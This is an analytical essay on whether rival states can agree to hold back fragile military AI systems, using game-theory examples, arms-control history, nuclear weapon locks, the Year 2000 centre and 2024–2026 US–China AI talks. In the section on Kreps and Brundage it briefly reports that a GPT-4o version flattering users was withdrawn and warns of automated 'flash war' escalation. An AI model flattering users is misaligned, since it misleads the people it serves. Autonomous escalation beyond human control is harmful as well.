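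None of this proves that A will wait. In the deployment game, A is better off if B waits, whatever A does. If A waits, B's restraint saves A from a loss of 10, and if A deploys, it has the only system. So A has a reason to urge caution on B even if A is about to deploy. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about similar games in 1990. B can check the claim that AI is fragile by testing its own system, but it can't learn A's plans that way.

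### Why states keep military information to themselves

Lindsey's *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* begins with a case from the American Civil War in which an army lost almost nothing by revealing its true strength. In September 1862 a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, and demanded its surrender. The garrison's commander, John Wilder, had just beaten off a much smaller force that made the same demand, so he suspected a bluff and asked to see the army for himself. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered.

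In the usual theory of war, a strong state always takes an opportunity to prove its strength, because proof wins concessions. Lindsey argues that both strong and weak states may prefer secrecy even if proof is free, because an enemy who lacks information may defend the wrong place. In 1943 the Allies diverted German troops from Sicily by pretending to have an army ready to invade Greece.

An example with invented numbers shows why an attacker might fight rather than reveal a weakness. Suppose he can take either of two routes, with a 60 per cent chance of winning if the defender guards the wrong one and a 30 per cent chance if the defender guards the right one. A defender who knows that both routes are usable has to guess, so the attacker's chance is 45 per cent. If war leaves each side worse off by 0.05 of the disputed territory's value, and they split the gain from avoiding it equally, the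 attacker gets 0.45 of the territory in a peaceful deal. But a defender who thinks that only the southern route is usable will guard that one. The attacker can then go north and expect 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, so he does better by saying nothing and fighting.

State A has reason to keep a specific flaw secret, whether the flaw is in its own AI system or in state B's. If A reveals a flaw in B's system, A loses the chance to surprise B, and if A reveals a flaw in its own, B learns where to attack. This matters to A even though it wants only safety, because it still has to plan for a war that B might start.

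The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a related problem in their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. When states agree to limit their weapons, inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but if they see too much, they make that state easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off undermined arms control among the great powers between the world wars, between the superpowers in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq accused United Nations inspectors of spying for the United States, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq.

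The trade-off is severe for software. To confirm that A's warning system is out of service, B's inspectors would have to see what it is connected to, and a map of those connections would help B plan an attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on the race to build AI with general abilities, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests starting with computing power, since few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. But he acknowledges that inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. A warning system might also use too few chips for inspectors to notice.

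In the same collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI, because military and civilian systems are often functionally identical. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. This would help with Jervis's second variable, whether states can tell threatening equipment from harmless equipment. B could then identify A's military systems, though it still wouldn't know whether A trusted them.

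Disclosure can also help a rival repair its system. A benefits if B's warning system raises fewer false alarms, but B is also more willing to deploy a system that works. When the two states' losses from fragility can differ, they keep waiting despite small errors of judgement only if those losses add up to more than 12. If both losses are 7, the states wait. If A's advice then lets B reduce its loss to 4, the sum falls to 11 and the advice leads to the deployment A hoped to prevent.

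B may also suspect a trick. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that Washington restricts China's access to high-end computer chips to keep the US technological lead. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) A Chinese official who hears Americans warn about unreliable military AI could reasonably wonder whether the warning is also meant to keep that lead.

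### Sharing the general fact and keeping the flaws secret

A could avoid much of this by announcing that such systems are generally fragile, without describing the flaws in its own. B's engineers can already read about this general weakness, so the announcement wouldn't show them where to attack or how to repair anything.

An announcement by A might still change B's decision, because B would learn that A's government accepts the research. In an earlier example, A was 90 per cent sure that B knew about the fragility, and thought that if B did know, there was an 80 per cent chance it would trust A enough to wait. A deployed, with an expected payoff of −2.56. Suppose a convincing announcement raises the 80 per cent to 95. The chance that B waits is then 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so A's expected payoff is −1.45 from waiting and −2.29 from deploying. A now waits, and its expected payoff is about 1.1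 higher than in the earlier example. A should make the announcement if it would lose less than that by doing so.

Disclosure carries some risk. If B knows that A distrusts its own system, B may hope that A's officers will dismiss a real alarm as a false one. In Lindsey's terms, A has told B something that could change how B would fight, without revealing a specific flaw. A can limit this risk by keeping its old radar in service and letting B know that it has.

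A minister can easily say that AI is fragile, but proving it is harder, and a rival can ignore a claim made without proof. Test results would be more convincing, but detailed results expose specific flaws. Even results from a retired system might help the rival, since inputs that deceive one model often deceive others.

Engineers from both states could instead build a model together, train it on invented radar data and make it fail in front of both ministers. Everyone in the room would see the same failure, and neither state would have to show its own system. The demonstration might still not persuade B's minister, who could believe that his own engineers had done better.

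Separating general fragility from specific flaws therefore addresses Lindsey's problem fairly well. It addresses Coe and Vaynman's problem only while the two states just want to share what they believe. To verify that neither has deployed, inspectors would need access to the real systems, which would again risk exposing the flaws.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States once disclosed a general weakness but kept the details secret. By 1960 it had stationed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft, and a visiting congressional delegation was alarmed by how lightly American soldiers guarded them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the armed forces to fit locks to the weapons in Europe. These locks, later called permissive action links, stop a crew from arming a weapon without a code from higher command.

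In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech at an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The administration wanted the Soviet government to hear about them because an unauthorized Soviet launch could kill as many Americans as an authorized one. American scientists also seem to have raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings. The United States kept the codes and circuits secret. Soviet forces later used locks of their own, though it is hard to know how much the American disclosure influenced them.

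Soviet leaders could learn from McNaughton's speech that Washington knew its weapons were open to misuse and had found a remedy. Because he spoke in public, the Americans also had good reason to think that Moscow knew this. But they learned nothing about whether Moscow saw the same danger in its own arsenal. Outsiders also couldn't tell how seriously American officers took the locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed decades later that the Air Force had set the unlocking codes on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros, which the Air Force denies.

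The comparison with AI fails mainly because a lock makes a weapon safer without making it more effective in an attack, so the United States could want one on every Soviet warhead. Repairs to AI often make it both safer and more effective. If A tells B how to stop its targeting software from mistaking buses for tanks, B's army will kill fewer civilians and hit more of A's tanks. Warning systems are a better match, since A benefits when B has fewer false alarms. But the basic idea of a code lock is simple enough to explain in a speech, and engineers have no remedy for fragile AI that is as simple. The United States also wasn't asking the Soviet Union to keep anything out of service.

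### The Year 2000 centre

In the 1990s the United States and Russia both worried about a flaw in their computers that would appear at a known moment. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900 and break down. Officials feared that a warning centre's screens would go blank at midnight, or show an attack that wasn't happening. Russia had already had a scare in January 1995, when its radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and the alarm reached President Yeltsin.

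Cooperation nearly collapsed in the spring of 1999, when Russia broke off military contacts in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. That September, the American and Russian defence ministers agreed to set up a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability in Colorado Springs. From late December until mid-January, about 20 Russian officers took turns sitting beside American officers and watching American data on missile launches, with direct lines to Moscow. If one side's screens failed, its officers could ask those next to them whether any missiles were in the air.

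The date change led to no known false alarm of a nuclear attack. The Americans did detect short-range missiles that Russia fired at Chechnya around New Year's Eve. A ground station that processed data from American reconnaissance satellites broke down for several hours, and the Pentagon soon publicly acknowledged the failure.

This came much closer to common knowledge than the speech about locks. Both governments had openly said that their computers might fail, and their officers watched the same screens in the same room. The arrangement also eased the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the Americans showed the Russians finished reports of launches without explaining how the sensors worked.

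Fragile AI is a harder problem than the Year 2000 fault. Engineers knew what caused that fault and when it would occur, and no enemy could choose when to trigger it or hide a decoy in it. Nobody could gain much by leaving it unfixed. The warning systems had also been in service for decades, so the officers in Colorado didn't have to decide whether either country should deploy one.

The centre closed within weeks. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent one in Moscow, but the two governments never put it into operation. A deadline had helped bring the officers together, and there is no such deadline for AI. A and B could still copy the centre's main idea without discussing AI. Officers who can ask the other side about an alarm depend less on their own system, however badly it works.

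### Talks between the United States and China

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is only weak evidence that either leader thinks AI systems are fragile, because a leader who trusts the machines may still want to keep power in his own hands. A's warning system would also comply with the agreement, since an officer decides whether to believe an alarm and the head of government decides how to respond. A could therefore deploy the system long before it was ready without breaking the promise.

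Unofficial talks go into more detail. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together former officials and AI specialists to discuss AI and international security. In 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms, a modest achievement, but two governments would need one to compare test results. The participants can speak more freely than diplomats, but they can't commit their governments, and serving ministers can ignore them.

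Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the two governments began a new series of talks in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place within the two countries' trade consultations. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Neither man decides when his country's armed forces deploy an AI system, so each side would still have to pass what it learned to its defence officials.

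At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If such an exchange covered military systems, it would come closer than any of the earlier agreements to what A and B need, because each side would learn which failures the other thinks worth looking for.

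The incident channel is less developed. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that one trigger for a message would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. In the Straits Times report, the investor Stephen Wu also asks who would staff each end of the channel. The researcher Christopher LaRoche sees a harder problem in the same report, which is that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government could assure the other that the intrusion wasn't deliberate. A record of honest messages about small incidents might help, because a government that had admitted several embarrassing failures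 would be easier to believe when it reported another.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's account and that of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, adds that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation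 as a whole.

The two presidents were in the room, so they may have common knowledge of what they said to each other, but their officers don't. An American commander who has heard Bessent's version can't assume that his Chinese counterpart has received the same instruction, or any at all. The two sides could easily fix this by signing a single text, so the lack of one is a reason to doubt how much they agreed on.

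It is unconfirmed whether the exchange due by November took place. UDN reported that both governments had settled on 27 November and their teams were discussing the agenda and participants. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the meeting as forthcoming. Abiri wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi could return to the subject in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

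### Whether common knowledge would be enough

Suppose diplomacy makes the fragility of both warning systems common knowledge. A no longer has to fear that B has missed the problem, but B may still deploy because it expects A to. If the loss from fragility, k, is 4, A still has to be 75 per cent sure that B will wait. A joint statement about fragility therefore needs an accompanying agreement to hold back, preferably with a way for each side to notice if the other breaks it.

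"Fragile" is also a vague word. Two ministers could sign the same statement that AI is unreliable while one estimates k at 1 and the other at 7. The first would then deploy without breaking any promise. Shared tests would be more useful than a joint statement because they could lead both governments to similar estimates of k.

A and B could also reduce doubt about each other's estimates by relying on one test result that they have seen together. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, restraint can fail because each side has a private estimate and worries that the other's is slightly different. With a shared result, this worry largely disappears, and both can wait at k = 4. They could still both deploy if each expected the other to.

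Where k is below 2, talking doesn't help, because each state deploys regardless of what it expects the other to do. Only a change in the payoffs could make them wait. If k were 1, a treaty that imposed a penalty of 2 on any state that deployed would in effect raise k to 3, and waiting would become possible.

Jervis thought the 1950s were safer because leaders overlooked how vulnerable their nuclear forces were. By the same reasoning, common knowledge of a weakness could do harm if the warning systems were already in service. If A and B both learned that an attacker could blind their warning systems, each might fear a first strike more. They would do better to share what they know before deploying the systems, or to bring their old radars back into service before sharing it.

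### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the 2025 collection that states should instead reduce the uncertainty by moving faster towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as a system that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. In her view, the most dangerous years are those before AGI arrives, when no government knows how capable its rivals' systems are or how those rivals would react under pressure. She compares them with the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quick and visible advance would shorten the time spent in this uncertainty. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival might interpret a blockade or a missile test.

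Brundage answers that speed makes companies and states careless. He writes that AI companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for months, but now typically give outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. Three leading companies have safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do so first. He expects the consequences of such haste to grow as armed forces adopt AI, leading at worst to a "flash war" in which automated systems escalate before any human can stop them. He wants governments to agree on safety standards, and ways of checking them, before a crisis. He recalls that the superpowers set up a hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown why they needed one.

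Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about whether faster development would lower the total risk of disaster by shortening the uncertain period, or increase it by raising the risk each year. Suppose the period would last ten years at a normal pace, with a 10 per cent chance of a disaster each year. The chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If faster development cut the period to three years but raised the yearly risk to 30 per cent, the chance would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. In this example, Kreps is right if haste raises the yearly risk to less than about 30 per cent, and Brundage is right if it raises it further. Neither estimates this increase. Brundage's examples show companies cutting corners under pressure, but they come from commercial products. Kreps relies on the early Cold War, when the crises eased for several reasons besides better information.

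Kreps also assumes that states will be moderately open, for example by publishing test results and letting others see how much computing power they use. She accepts that a state may be worse off if it opens up while its rival stays secret. Brundage wants much of the same openness, so they disagree more about whether governments can combine openness with speed than about openness itself.

A already has a fair idea of what B's system can do, but wants to know whether B's leaders realise how it can fail. Faster progress would resolve doubts about capability but not about this, since B's leaders could build a far more capable system and still overrate it. Kreps's most useful suggestion for A and B is that armed forces should test AI systems early and agree on shared procedures for errors, much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft. A and B could do that while both systems were still in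 the laboratory.
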